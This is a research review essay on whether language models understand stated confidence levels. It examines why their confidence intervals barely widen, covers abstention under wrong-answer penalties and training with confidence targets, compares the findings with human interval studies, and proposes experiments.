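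Some of the excess confidence may come from a small set of components inside the model. In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) found such a set in two models with 3 billion parameters, where it raises reported confidence in wrong answers. Removing 3,000 of more than 500,000 internal connections eliminated 74% to 79% of the models' preference for high confidence ratings over low ones. This result applies to selected errors, in which the model reported less confidence after the researchers replaced its wrong answer with the right one. Zhao and colleagues stress that they measured a tendency to report high confidence, not the model's actual uncertainty.

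### A spread is not a concept of confidence

The spread in a language model's answers could be a by-product of how it generates numbers, which wouldn't show that the model understands confidence. Someone whose bathroom scale varies by a kilogram can weigh himself 100 times, discard the extreme readings, and get a 90% interval for the next reading, even though the scale doesn't understand what 90% means.

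In the studies that produced intervals, the researchers supplied the percentage. Epstein and colleagues added up token probabilities until they passed the requested level, so a higher level would have produced wider intervals for any model that wasn't certain of its answer. Piskorz and colleagues trained their probe separately for each quantile. The models did not have to connect 95% with a smaller risk of a miss than 60%, because the researchers' calculations already included that connection.

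The evidence therefore counts against the idea that models generally have no uncertainty to report, at least for the small and medium-sized models tested. The evidence is less clear on whether their spread is the right size, particularly for numerical answers. It also doesn't distinguish between the two causes that Bahaj and colleagues proposed, since a model with a sound spread could give unchanging intervals for either reason.

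Kumaran and colleagues' results go a little further, because a model that assesses its own answer and later reports the assessment does more than a bathroom scale. But judging whether an answer is right is a different task from choosing how far to move an interval's two bounds when the requested confidence level rises from 60% to 95%.

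## Can a model change its stated confidence when told to?

Some models have a usable estimate of their own uncertainty, but their stated confidence reflects only part of it. Perhaps they can't adjust their stated confidence when a user tells them to. But instructions about confidence differ, and a model may be able to follow only some of them.

To follow the instruction "Be cautious", a model has to sound less sure. It can do this by reporting lower numbers for every answer, so success shows only that wording affects the numbers. To follow "Answer only if you are more than 90% sure", it has to compare its own chance of being right with a threshold. If it mostly declines questions it would have got wrong, and at least 90% of its remaining answers are right, it has used both the percentage and an estimate of its own uncertainty. For "Give a range that you are 90% sure of", it has to choose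 two bounds that leave only 10% of its probability outside the range. A model could do this one bound at a time, for example by checking whether it is 95% sure that the Danube is longer than 1,900 km, but it would have to find the right numbers to check.

### An early verdict

Pawitan and Holmes (2024), in *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models*, concluded that the models of the time had no "internally coherent sense of confidence". They asked GPT-4o, GPT-4-turbo and Mistral Large 2 a total of 483 questions about causes, logical fallacies and statistical puzzles. They asked each model for a confidence score from 0 to 100, and also told it to think again and checked whether it kept its answer.

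On the fallacies, GPT-4o and GPT-4-turbo gave every answer a confidence score of 100, although no model got more than about 70% right at the first attempt. When told to think again, GPT-4-turbo and Mistral changed so many right answers that their accuracy fell. How often a model changed its answer depended on how the researchers phrased the request.

This is good evidence that the reported scores were poor, but weaker evidence that the models had no sense of confidence. "Please think again carefully" can sound like a hint that the answer was wrong, so a model may change its answer out of deference rather than doubt. GPT-4o's scores on the causal questions were also somewhat informative, since it was right 80% of the time when it reported at least 95 and 60% of the time when it reported less.

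Later work supports the complaint about phrasing. Xia's (2026) doctoral thesis, *Identifying Influences on Language Model Trustworthiness*, found that confidence estimates often change with the prompt but not with the meaning of the answer. Xia also traced reported confidence to training data, and the results suggest that models may learn to express confidence from linguistic patterns rather than from evidence about the answer. If so, a model could lower its stated confidence sharply when asked to be cautious without lowering it more for the answers that are likely to be wrong.

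### Asking for caution or boldness

*SteerConf* (Zhou, Jin and colleagues, 2025) compared four variants of a prompt with an ordinary request for an answer and a confidence score. The table shows how many percentage points each variant changed GPT-3.5's average reported confidence across seven sets of questions.

| Variant | What it tells the model | Change in average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Very cautious | Avoid high confidence in wrong answers, and give almost every answer low confidence | −26.0 to −14.7 |
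| Cautious | Avoid high confidence in wrong answers | −1.6 to 0.0 |
| Confident | Avoid low confidence in right answers | −1.8 to −0.1 |
| Very confident | Avoid low confidence in right answers, and give almost every answer high confidence | −0.7 to +5.4 |

Only the instruction to "give almost every answer low confidence" changed the average a great deal, and the model can follow it without assessing its answers. The matching instruction to give high confidence could raise the average only a little, because GPT-3.5 was already very confident. The two milder variants are harder to follow, since avoiding high confidence in wrong answers requires some ability to tell which answers are wrong. Both left the average almost unchanged, and the "confident" variant lowered it slightly on all seven sets.

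A model's average confidence can't show whether it followed its real chance of being right on each question. Suppose a model answers ten questions, gets six easy ones right and four hard ones wrong, and reports 90% confidence for all of them. If told to be more cautious, it might lower every answer to 60%, or it might keep the easy ones at 90% and lower the hard ones to 15%. Both responses average 60%, but only the second gives lower confidence to the answers that were wrong.

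| | Six right answers | Four wrong answers | Average confidence | Calibration error | Ranking accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the instruction | 90% | 90% | 90% | 30 points | 0.5 |
| Uniform shift in tone | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0 points | 0.5 |
| Shift that follows the chance of being right | 90% | 15% | 60% | 12 points | 1.0 |

Both responses bring the average down to 60%, which is also the share of right answers. The uniform shift has the lower calibration error, because 60% of the answers marked "60%" are right, but it doesn't show the user which answers to check. If the user then asks for only the answers above 75% confidence, the uniform shift leaves none, while the other response leaves exactly the six right ones.

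In one example from Zhou and colleagues, the shift in confidence looks useful rather than uniform. On an object-counting task, GPT-3.5 had reported 100% confidence in answers that were right only half the time. With the "very cautious" prompt, about 90% of the answers it still marked 100% were right, and about 10% of those it marked 10% were right. Ranking accuracy rose by 29%. The instruction seems to have brought out information that the model's habit of reporting 100% had hidden. However, the researchers chose this task as an illustration, and the gain may be smaller on other tasks.

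Their full method is less informative about what the model can do. It asks each question with all five prompts and multiplies the average confidence by two measures of how well the replies agree. Neither measure can exceed 1, so the formula can't raise the average. Lowering confidence tends to help any overconfident model. The method cut GPT-3.5's average calibration error from 41.8 to 20.7 points, but it raised the error of Meta's Llama 3 on business ethics questions from 15.0 to 26.5.

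### Penalties for wrong answers

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proposed that tests of language models should state a confidence target, t, in the prompt. A model should answer only if its confidence is above t. It gets 1 point for a right answer and 0 for "I don't know", and loses t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. The penalty is 1 point at a target of 50%, 9 points at 90% and 99 points at 99%.

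These penalties make honesty the best policy. If the model's chance of being right is q, its expected score for answering is:

q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t) = (q − t)/(1 − t)

This is positive when q is greater than t, so the model should answer in exactly those cases. Conversely, a penalty of λ points implies a threshold of λ/(1 + λ), which is 50% for a penalty of 1 and about 91% for a penalty of 10.

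In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) told 11 frontier models the penalty for a wrong answer, let them abstain and asked them to maximise their expected score. The questions covered school mathematics, medicine and graduate-level science, and the penalties ranged from 1 to 100 points. The models typically abstained on less than 1% of questions and got more than 10% wrong. At a penalty of 100, a model that answers everything and is wrong 10% of the time averages −9.1 points per question, while one that never answers scores 0. Models with reasoning training showed no special advantage.

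In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) also asked ten models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash, to report their confidence, so they could compare it with each decision. Reported confidence stayed the same as the penalty rose from 0.1 to 100 points, which is correct because a heavier penalty does not make an answer less likely to be right. The models' decisions also hardly changed, although they should have.

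GPT-5-nano shows the conflict most clearly. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, it reported an average confidence of 51%. With penalties of 10 points or more for a wrong answer, it should have answered only when its confidence was at least 91%. It kept answering anyway, and its decisions agreed with its reported confidence only 19% of the time. Its average score was −0.69 on a scale that goes down to about −1. The score would have been close to zero if a simple program had made the decisions by comparing the reported confidence with the right threshold. Telling the model to use its reported confidence when deciding made almost no difference.

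For people, stating a probability and acting on it are separate skills. Someone who knows that a fair coin lands heads half the time will still switch between heads and tails too often when making up a series of tosses. A model might likewise describe a distribution correctly but fail to produce answers that follow it. That failure alone would not explain intervals that don't change, because a model that can describe its belief by a centre and a spread can calculate the bounds without sampling.

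### Thresholds stated as percentages

Models do respond when the prompt states a confidence threshold. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o and three other models 1,000 factual questions with four options each. (This study is separate from Kumaran's work on how Gemma forms its confidence ratings.) The prompt told the model to judge silently how likely its answer was to be right, and to answer only if that likelihood was above a threshold between 0% and 100%. Otherwise, it should choose a fifth option, asking an all-knowing model for advice.

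GPT-4o chose the fifth option, declining to answer, more often as the threshold rose. The researchers measured its confidence on each question using its token probabilities from an earlier round without that option. At a given threshold, GPT-4o was more likely to decline questions on which it had been less confident, a pattern that a uniform shift towards declining would not have produced. The threshold and its earlier confidence affected its decisions about equally, and both had far larger effects than the question's general difficulty.

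GPT-4o was much too cautious, however. A perfect model with 80% confidence would answer at any threshold below 80%. According to the researchers' statistical fit, GPT-4o at 80% confidence was equally likely to answer or decline when the threshold was 46%. In the same fit, that threshold was about 10% at 60% confidence and about 82% at 100% confidence. DeepSeek's model gave its own confidence and the threshold nearly equal weight, while GPT-4o and Qwen gave their own confidence too much weight and Gemma too little.

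Higher thresholds also made GPT-4o's remaining answers more accurate, but only slightly. If the published effect is per percentage point of threshold, raising the threshold from 0% to 90% would lift an accuracy of 64% to only about 73%. A user who asks for answers that are 90% likely to be right does not get them. The model uses both the threshold and its own confidence to decide whether to answer, but its confidence imperfectly predicts which answers are right.

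Gemma's results matter most for the instruction-following explanation. With the prompt that worked for GPT-4o, Gemma declined fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%, and the threshold had no significant effect. Kumaran and colleagues then had another model write 20 paraphrases of the prompt. With 13 of them, Gemma declined more than 80% of questions at a threshold of 100%. The researchers used the paraphrase that produced the strongest response, so the size of Gemma's response means little. With that paraphrase, Gemma's decisions depended on its confidence as well as the threshold, and choosing the strongest response did not guarantee the dependence on confidence. Researchers who tested only the original prompt would have concluded that Gemma could not follow the instruction.

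It is unclear why these models adjusted and the ones in the penalty tests did not. Wang and colleagues never told the models the threshold, so a model had to work out that a penalty of 10 points calls for 91% confidence. Their prompt also told the model to provide its best answer. Asking an all-knowing model for advice may also have been more attractive than answering "ABSTAIN". The models themselves differed too. Mohamadi and colleagues blame training that rewards right answers and gives "I don't know" no more credit than a wrong one, and they conclude that prompts can't override it. Gemma did respond to rewording, so that conclusion seems too strong for models in general, though it may hold for those with heavy reasoning training.

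A model that widens its interval when asked for 95% confidence instead of 60% is still giving an answer, so a habit of always answering can't explain intervals that stay the same. The threshold results are more relevant because they show that some models can combine a percentage in the prompt with their own uncertainty. If such models give unchanging intervals, the problem is probably in how they produce the bounds or how the request is worded, not a general inability to adjust when told to.

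### Training a model to follow the percentage

In reinforcement learning, a program scores a model's answers and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Mohamadi and colleagues included the penalty for wrong answers in this score when they trained a small Qwen model on logic puzzles. A penalty of 1 point cut the model's errors from 15% to below 2%. It declined to answer about 60% of the hard puzzles but only about 10% of the easy ones, so it had learned more than a general reluctance to answer. A penalty of 20 points made the model decline every puzzle.

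Training with fixed penalties also worked on competition-style mathematics and on medical questions, where it carried over to a medical test the model had not trained on. But each model learned one penalty and so one threshold. A single model trained with varying penalties stated in the prompt became only slightly more cautious as the penalty rose.

Wu and colleagues (2025) had earlier tried varying the threshold in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*. They drew a random threshold for each training example, stated it in the prompt and set the penalty to match, but the trained model declined to answer about as often at every threshold. This looks like the same failure as the unchanging intervals, even though this model was trained to respond to the threshold.

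He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, traced that failure to the training method. The method has the model answer the same question several times, subtracts the average score and divides by the standard deviation of the scores. Suppose half the attempts are wrong and half are "I don't know":

| Target | Scores | After subtracting the average | After dividing by the standard deviation |
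|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −1 and 0 | −0.5 and +0.5 | −1 and +1 |
| 90% | −9 and 0 | −4.5 and +4.5 | −1 and +1 |

The division in the last step cancels the heavier penalty, so training punishes a wrong answer equally at both targets unless the same group of attempts also includes a right answer and an "I don't know". Few groups included all three. He and colleagues left out the division. They also gradually shrank the scores for high targets during training to keep huge penalties from making it unstable. When they put the division back, the model again ignored the target.

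One study trained two Qwen models on 30,000 questions in mathematics and general knowledge, with targets up to 90%, and tested them on eight benchmarks. As the target rose from 10% to 90%, the smaller model went from declining about 19% of questions to about 49%. Its accuracy on the rest rose from about 68% to 81%, still short of the 90% target on average. Models trained without a working signal for the target hardly changed their behavior.

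The alternative is to train a model to report its confidence accurately and let a program compare the report with the target. He and colleagues compared such a model, trained with a method called RLCR, with their own. The larger RLCR model fell short of the targets by an average of 2.5 percentage points on the pooled questions, compared with 0.1 for theirs. Among the smaller models, RLCR had the better overall score, which also rewards answering when an answer is likely to be right. The RLCR models reported confidence only in multiples of ten, although the prompt didn't require it, so a program using those reports would treat targets of 82% and 88% the same.

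The interval score could similarly serve as a training reward. Its penalty for a miss grows with the requested level, so a model would earn more reward by widening its intervals as the level rises. The division that made Wu and colleagues' attempt fail might do less harm here. It would remove the overall size of the scores, but when some attempts miss the truth and others don't, the penalty for a miss relative to the penalty for extra width would still depend on the level. This prediction is based only on the formula.

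### What transfer can show

Good results on questions like those in training don't show that a model has learned a general ability, because it may only have learned how often to decline at each confidence target. That habit can't be expected to work on new subjects, where the right share of questions to decline is different. A model that compares the target with its own chance of being right should do well wherever it can estimate that chance. Transfer to new targets, subjects and wordings is therefore evidence of a general ability, and failure to transfer is evidence of a learned habit.

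There is little evidence on how models handle confidence targets they weren't trained on. He and colleagues tested targets at every percentage point up to 95% on competition mathematics, with 1,024 attempts per question, and the model continued to decline more as the target rose. But the training targets included every whole percentage up to 90%, so only the last five points were new. A model following the simple rule "larger number, decline more" would also decline more between 90% and 95%.

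The results differed by subject. On competition mathematics, the larger model solved only 27% of the problems when it had to answer all of them, but its accuracy on the problems it chose to answer met every target up to 90%, so it must have been good at recognising which ones it could solve. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, it got 8% right when it had to answer everything. It fell short of the ten accuracy targets by an average of 37 points, which implies that only about 9% of the answers it chose to give were right. It declined many more of these questions than a model with ordinary training, but hardly improved its choice of which to answer.

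Mathematics was part of the training, so this contrast could reflect a learned habit. But the training also included general-knowledge questions, and on a test set from the same source, the model came within one point of the targets on average. It may have the general ability but be unable to identify which obscure questions it can answer correctly. On graduate-level science, which was not in the training, it fell short by an average of 7 points, compared with 11 for the model with ordinary training, so some of the benefit carried over.

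None of these tests changed the format from declining questions to giving intervals. If training on thresholds also made a model's intervals widen correctly, that would be much better evidence of a general ability, because the model would have to apply the same idea of confidence to a task it was never rewarded for. Even then, training on 30,000 questions might have created the ability rather than revealed an existing one. Gemma's response to a reworded prompt is better evidence of an existing ability, since rewording a prompt involves no training.

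## Could a narrow belief or the form of the question explain flat intervals?

Both causes that Bahaj and colleagues proposed are problems with how a model handles the requested percentage. But a model could handle the percentage correctly and still give nearly the same interval at every level. Its belief might lack the tails that a high-confidence interval should cover. It might have picked up people's habit of giving narrow, useful ranges rather than wide, safe ones. Or it might vary its intervals with the confidence level if the question had a different format.

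### A narrow belief still has a level response

A narrow belief alone doesn't make intervals flat. A model that estimates the Danube's length at 2,500 km with a spread of only 10 km should give an interval 17 km wide at 60% confidence and 39 km wide at 95%. Both are far too narrow, but the second is still 2.3 times as wide as the first.

The 60% and 95% intervals can coincide only if the belief puts substantial probability on exactly the two bounds. If the lower bound is 1,900 km both times, at least 17.5% of the probability (20% − 2.5%) must be on exactly 1,900 km, and the same holds for the upper bound. Nobody believes that about a river's length, but it is more plausible for a model that considers only a few round numbers. If the model gives 25% to 2,000 km, 50% to 2,500 km and 25% to 3,000 km, then 2,000 to 3,000 km is the correct interval at every level from 60% to 95%. But average widths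 would stay flat only if probability were concentrated on both bounds for nearly every question.

### The perception tunnel

Epstein and colleagues offer a more specific theory, which they call the perception tunnel. They assume that a model has a full belief about the answer but perceives only a slice of it on each query. The slice holds a fixed share b of the total probability, and its position varies randomly between queries. The model treats the slice as its whole belief and correctly calculates the requested interval from it. Such a model would understand the requested percentage and follow it, but would underestimate its own uncertainty.

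At a requested level of 90%, the interval holds 90% of the slice, which is 0.9 × b of the full belief. If the full belief is sound, this gives:

coverage = b × requested level

(One line in the paper's appendix divides by b instead, apparently by mistake.) As the requested level approaches 100%, coverage levels off at b, so the plateau gives an estimate of b, about 0.65 in FermiEval. The table applies this value to the Danube example, with a best guess of 2,500 km and a spread of 300 km. The slice comes from the middle of the belief.

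| Requested level | Predicted coverage | Width from the slice (km) | Width from the full belief (km) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 39.0% | 306 | 504 |
| 90% | 58.5% | 489 | 984 |
| 95% | 61.8% | 524 | 1,176 |
| 99% | 64.4% | 553 | 1,545 |

From 90% to 99% confidence, the interval from the slice widens by only 13%, while the proper interval widens by 57%. A 13% change would be hard to notice in FermiEval's results.

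In an appendix, Epstein and colleagues suggest that a model's own reasoning narrows the range of answers it considers. For their question about the total weight of the world's ants, a model might assume a quadrillion ants in one reply and ten quadrillion in another. The rest of each reply is multiplication, so the result looks nearly certain, and most of the uncertainty lies between replies. They define a measure of this effect as the drop in the entropy (roughly, the spread) of the model's predictions after it has reasoned, but they report no measured values.

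Under the theory, the model's real belief is the full distribution. One could object that each reply expresses its own, narrower belief and reports it accurately. Epstein and colleagues anticipate this and argue that a model's belief should account for what it would have concluded on other attempts. That seems right for anyone who relies on the interval, since the user gets one reply and can't know which part of the distribution it came from.

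### Testing the theory

The theory's predictions for 90%, 95% and 99% are within five points of GPT-4o-mini's measured coverage in FermiEval. But a constant coverage of 62%, whatever the requested percentage, fits the measurements slightly better. The theory was designed to explain this plateau, so matching it is weak support for the theory.

Gross errors could produce the same plateau. Suppose a model uses its whole belief and is perfectly calibrated on 65% of the questions, but is wildly wrong on the other 35%. Its coverage is then 0.65 times the requested level, as in the tunnel theory. GPT-4o-mini's misses in FermiEval were often very large, which makes gross errors at least as plausible an explanation as a truncated belief.

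Lower levels make a better test, because the theory predicts that coverage will rise from 39% to 62% as the requested level rises from 60% to 95%. In Bahaj and colleagues' data, coverage hardly rises over that range. Answers that a model knows outright could hide part of the rise. If GPT-4o-mini knew half the answers on MMLU, and b was 0.65 for the rest, its coverage should have risen from about 70% to 81%. Without step-by-step reasoning, it fell from 69% to 67%.

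A smaller b would bring the prediction closer to the data, and the theory allows b to differ between models and questions. To keep the predicted rise on MMLU below one point, b would have to be less than 0.1. On FinQA, where GPT-4o-mini's coverage did rise from 17% to 21%, the theory fits if the model knew 10% of the answers and b was 0.13 for the others. But if b has to be 0.65 for one set of questions and 0.13 or less for others, the theory explains little unless there is a way to predict b in advance.

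Interval widths avoid this problem because the theory predicts widening whatever the value of b. A very thin slice of a smooth belief is almost evenly spread, and the interval from an evenly spread belief widens in proportion to the requested level. Going from 60% to 95% should therefore widen it by a factor of 0.95 / 0.60, or 1.58. With a normally distributed belief, thicker slices give larger factors, up to 2.3 for the whole belief. GPT-3.5-turbo's average length score on FinQA should have risen from 0.46 to roughly 0.64, but the plotted values stay between about 0.46 and 0.49. The tunnel theory therefore doesn't fully explain the results for these older models. It might still explain why their intervals were too narrow, while something else explains why they didn't widen.

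The theory better fits the frontier models in QuantSightBench, which it was not designed to explain. With b at 0.8, the shortfall in coverage would grow from 16 points at a requested level of 80% to 19 at 95%, in line with the pattern Qin and Andriushchenko found. An interval from the middle of the belief would widen by a factor of 1.28 between 80% and 95%, compared with 1.53 for the full belief. So a model could understand the percentage, follow it exactly and still widen its intervals too little. However, gross errors on one question in five would give the same coverage figures.

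Asking a model the same question repeatedly could test the tunnel theory, because under that theory both bounds should move together from one reply to the next. With b at 0.65 and a requested level of 90%, one reply about the Danube might be 1,950 to 2,590 km and another 2,410 to 3,050 km. If the model were merely inconsistent about how wide to make its intervals, one bound would tend to go down as the other went up. Epstein and colleagues also prove that pooling many replies recovers the full belief, even when b is unknown. In 100 replies at 90%, the fifth-lowest lower bound and the fifth-highest upper bound should be close to the ends of the proper interval, 2,008 to 2,992 km. They did not test pooling on a model. Better coverage after pooling would not confirm the theory by itself, since pooling widens intervals whenever the bounds vary at random.

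### People's intervals barely respond either

Yaniv and Foster (1997), in *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation*, asked three groups the same 42 general-knowledge questions. One group answered as if a friend had asked in casual conversation, and chose how precise to be, for instance by naming a decade or a century. The second group gave 95% intervals, and the third gave a best guess and a plus-or-minus error.

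| How people answered | Number of people | Typical width | Coverage | Widening needed for 95% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual estimate | 44 | 11.4 | 55% | 9 times |
| 95% interval | 43 | 13.2 | 43% | 17 times |
| Best guess, plus or minus | 44 | 12.9 | 45% | 15 times |

People who had to be 95% sure gave ranges of much the same width as people who were chatting, with no significant difference between them. Coverage was higher for the casual estimates partly because people who knew nothing could mark the whole scale, which always contained the truth. Without those answers, coverage was 46%.

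Their ranges did widen when they were less certain. Among the casual estimates, coverage was between 37% and 56% on every scale except the coarsest. If people had used a single scale for every question, coverage would have varied from 5% on the finest of these scales to 67% on the coarsest. They must have chosen coarser scales when they knew less. In the terms used earlier for language models, people adjusted to difficulty but hardly to the requested level.

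This study compared asking for 95% confidence with stating no level. Teigen and Jørgensen did vary the level, and found that interval widths were also stable when they stated it in words instead of as a number. People were less overconfident when they chose an interval with no assigned level than when they were asked for 90% confidence. Teigen and Jørgensen concluded that interval width and degree of confidence have different causes and are not interchangeable ways to express uncertainty.

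Soll and Klayman (2004) found that people's intervals were sometimes only 40% as wide as they needed to be. With normally distributed errors, an 80% interval of that width would contain the truth 39% of the time. The same people were much less overconfident when they chose between two answers. General overconfidence should have shown up in both tasks, so something about producing an interval must make overconfidence worse.

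### Useful ranges instead of safe ones

Yaniv and Foster's *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty* (1995) explains narrow ranges as a compromise between accuracy and informativeness. A wide range is more likely to be right but tells the listener less. In one experiment, people compared two estimates of how many countries belonged to the United Nations in 1987, "140–150" and "50–300". They knew the true number was 159, which only the wider range contained, but 90% preferred the narrower one.

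To capture this preference, Yaniv and Foster divide the error by the width of the range:

normalised error = (true value − middle of the range) / width

The range 140–150 has a normalised error of 1.4, and 50–300 has one of about −0.06. A listener accepts the larger normalised error because the range is 25 times narrower. Speakers are also rewarded sooner for being informative than for being right, because the listener can see at once that a range is narrow but often learns only later whether it was correct.

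People make the same compromise when they have explicit instructions about confidence. In *Control Over Grain Size in Memory Reporting* (2008), respondents could make their answers as coarse as they liked, but they often violated a confidence criterion to stay informative, particularly when they knew little. People who know little can't give an answer that is both safe and informative, and a "don't know" option let respondents avoid this conflict. FermiEval's prompt had no such option, since every reply had to end with two bounds.

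This makes flat human intervals look more reasonable. On average, the 95% intervals in the 1997 study would have needed to be 17 times as wide. Someone who had dated an event to 1920–1930 would have to answer "1840 to 2010", which sounds like a refusal to answer.

If a researcher asks for a 95% interval, a narrower range is the wrong answer, even if it would suit a conversation between friends. The informativeness explanation can account for the mistake as a sensible habit carried into an unusual task, but it doesn't make the answer correct. Incentives may also matter. If researchers pay people for having 90% of their intervals contain the truth, the easiest way to earn the money is to give nine limitless ranges and one absurdly narrow one. The interval score removes that trick, so it would be a fairer way to pay people and to test whether they can widen their intervals when doing so earns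 them more.

### What follows for language models

When people give intervals of similar width whatever confidence level they are asked for, we can treat this as a habit only because they otherwise seem to know what 90% means. We need separate evidence that a language model knows this, from tasks such as judging someone else's intervals.

Similar results do not imply a similar cause, either. People care about their reputation and want to help the listener. A language model may have neither motive, but its training could produce the same behaviour in two ways.

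The simplest explanation is imitation. If people write ranges of about the same width whatever confidence they claim, a model trained on their text may learn to do the same. But its training text also includes statistical tables and forecasts, in which a formula makes the 95% interval wider than the 80% one. A model that imitates its training text should therefore widen its intervals more on questions that resemble statistical forecasts than on trivia. The published results fit this prediction, since the models that widened their intervals were answering forecasting questions. But those models were also much stronger, so the results are weak evidence for imitation.

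Human feedback could also lead models to give narrow intervals, because developers often train chat models on people's judgments of which answer is better. If those judges react as Yaniv and Foster's participants did, they will favour a narrow range that just misses over a wide one that is right, and the model will learn to give narrower ranges that contain the right answer less often. This is conjecture, as none of the interval studies examined how training rewarded the models' ranges. It would explain narrow intervals more easily than flat ones, because a judge who saw "95%" in the request might still expect a somewhat wider range than at a lower confidence level.

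Either explanation could hold whether or not the model has the concept of confidence. For example, a model could copy the ranges people give with or without any idea of how often those ranges miss the true value.

### Asking people in other ways

If the pull towards informative answers narrows people's ranges, questions that remove that pull should widen them. Teigen and Jørgensen got wider intervals when they asked for "improbable" high and low values, and when they asked "more than" and "less than" questions separately. *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy* (2020) reports that Soll and Klayman's participants were more overconfident when they gave a single 80% interval than when they gave a lower and an upper bound separately, each at 90%, although the two requests should produce the same interval.

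Haran had people assign a probability to each of several fixed ranges that together covered every possible value, so the probabilities had to add up to 100%. The intervals from these answers contained the truth significantly more often than the same people's 90% intervals or the intervals between their 5th and 95th percentile estimates. People couldn't narrow a range to make an answer more informative, because the researcher had set the ranges.

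These results also fit another explanation, that extra questions make people think of more possibilities. Someone asked for a high value separately may look for reasons why the answer could be high. Under either explanation, people's ordinary intervals leave out uncertainty that they express when asked differently.

The blog post *How To Survey Confidence* quotes a study in which experts gave realistic lower and upper limits and a best guess, and only then rated their confidence in the range, instead of being asked for a range at a set confidence level. Their 80% intervals contained the truth 68.1% of the time, much closer to the target than in earlier studies. The comparison is with other researchers' experiments, so differences between the experts or the questions could account for some of the improvement.

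Bahaj and colleagues' prompt described the chance of a miss on each side of the interval, which resembles the two-bound question that helps people, but the models' intervals stayed flat. However, the models gave both bounds in one reply, so this did not test asking for each bound in a separate question.

### One level at a time or several together

Each FermiEval prompt specifies a single confidence level, and the model answers without seeing its intervals for other levels. Even a model that has learned that a 95% interval should be wider than a 60% one has to choose each width without another interval to compare it with. If a prompt requests both intervals together, the model can widen the 60% interval to get the 95% one.

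Renda, Ross and colleagues (2025), in *OPENESTIMATE*, asked for whole distributions instead of single intervals. Their 178 questions concern averages and shares in public-health, salary and company-funding data, often for unusual groups such as adults who have diabetes and take medication for depression. They compared three ways of asking OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-4o for a distribution:

- its type and parameters, such as the centre and spread of a normal distribution
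- the 5th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 95th percentiles, all in one reply
- the mean and standard deviation

People's intervals depend heavily on how the question is asked, but these two models gave distributions with similar accuracy and calibration in all three formats. None of the formats was a plain request for an interval at one confidence level, so the comparison can't show whether that request gives worse results.

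If a model gives the parameters of a distribution or a standard deviation, a program can calculate the interval for any confidence level, so the intervals automatically widen by the right proportion as the level rises. The spread itself can still be too small, and better questions about the level would not fix that. On the company-funding questions, even the best models needed three standard deviations either side of the mean to include 80% of the true values. With a normal distribution of the right size, 1.28 would be enough, so their spreads were less than half as large as they should have been.

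The percentile format does test whether intervals widen as the confidence level rises, since a central 50% interval lies between the 25th and 75th percentiles and a 90% interval between the 5th and 95th. For a normal distribution, the 90% interval should be 2.44 times as wide as the 50% interval. But the prompt's example of a normal distribution uses summer temperatures of 22, 24, 26, 28 and 30 degrees, which makes the 90% interval only twice as wide. A model that copied this pattern would produce nested intervals that widen too little. Nested intervals are therefore poor evidence of understanding here, because a model could get most of the answer from the order of the percentiles and the worked example.

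### One probability or five

*Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026) shows how much the answer format can change the numbers that models report. Jhang asked 15 model configurations, including recent OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models, how likely a statement about an everyday scene was to be true. In one format, the model gave a single percentage. In the other, it gave five percentages, each with a weight, and Jhang took the weighted average.

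The five-estimate format reduced the share of extreme answers (5% or less, or 95% or more) in all 15 configurations, by 6.5 to 39.1 percentage points. Some of this drop comes from averaging the estimates. A model that would have answered 97% might give 99%, 97%, 94%, 90% and 85%, which average 93% if the weights are equal.

Averaging can also weaken a model's response to evidence. When models gave a single percentage, a new fact moved their answers in the right direction by 16 to 29 points on average. When they gave five estimates, the change in this movement ranged from 13.7 points smaller to 0.5 points larger. In 14 of the 15 configurations, the estimate with the highest weight moved more than the weighted average.

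The scenes have no known true probabilities, so Jhang could not tell which format was better calibrated. The models also judged statements rather than choosing bounds, so for intervals the result is mainly a reason not to read too much into widths from a single prompt. A format could flatten the widths only by affecting some confidence levels more than others. If it narrowed every interval by the same proportion, the 95% interval would still be wider than the 60% one by the usual factor.

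### Rounding

Rounding can produce flat intervals on individual questions. Jhang cites earlier work in which models' reported confidence was mostly a multiple of five, and models may also prefer round numbers as bounds. If bounds are rounded to the nearest 500 km, the proper interval for the Danube's length is 2,000 to 3,000 km at every confidence level from 60% to 95%. A model that calculated the intervals correctly and then rounded them would therefore appear to ignore the requested level.

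Over many questions, the effects of rounding should largely cancel out. If the proper bounds are equally likely to fall anywhere between two round numbers, rounding widens some intervals and narrows others, leaving the average width unchanged. The average width would then still rise by the full factor between 60% and 95%, so ordinary rounding is unlikely to explain why the average length scores in Bahaj and colleagues' study stayed so flat.

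## Which experiments would tell the explanations apart?

Telling the explanations apart requires a series of experiments that give the same models the same questions and change only the task. Researchers have already run parts of this series. A test is labelled "proposed here" if none of the studies discussed so far included it, though other studies may have.

### Questions and levels

The programme needs about 200 numerical questions that the model is unsure of. Researchers could remove most of the questions it knows by asking each one 20 times beforehand and dropping those that always get the same answer. The models tested should include one whose intervals stayed about the same width in earlier tests, a frontier model, and an open model whose activations researchers can read.

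Each model gives intervals at 60%, 70%, 80%, 90% and 95%, the levels Bahaj and colleagues used, with a new conversation for each. The bounds should be ordinary numbers, because the format Epstein and colleagues used allows both bounds to be the same power of ten. The interval then has a width of zero, which has no logarithm.

The experiments should also include confidence levels well below 90%. Epstein and colleagues tested only levels of 90% and above, and suggest that coverage stayed flat because models struggle to distinguish rare events of different magnitudes. A model with that weakness might widen its intervals properly as the requested level rises from 60% to 80%, and stop widening them only at the highest levels.

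Another prompt should ask the question without mentioning confidence. Qin and Andriushchenko note that GPT-5.1 volunteers a range when asked to forecast Montreal's population in 2027. If a model's intervals at all five confidence levels match the range it gives without a stated level, it is probably giving a default range regardless of the level requested.

### A slope for each question

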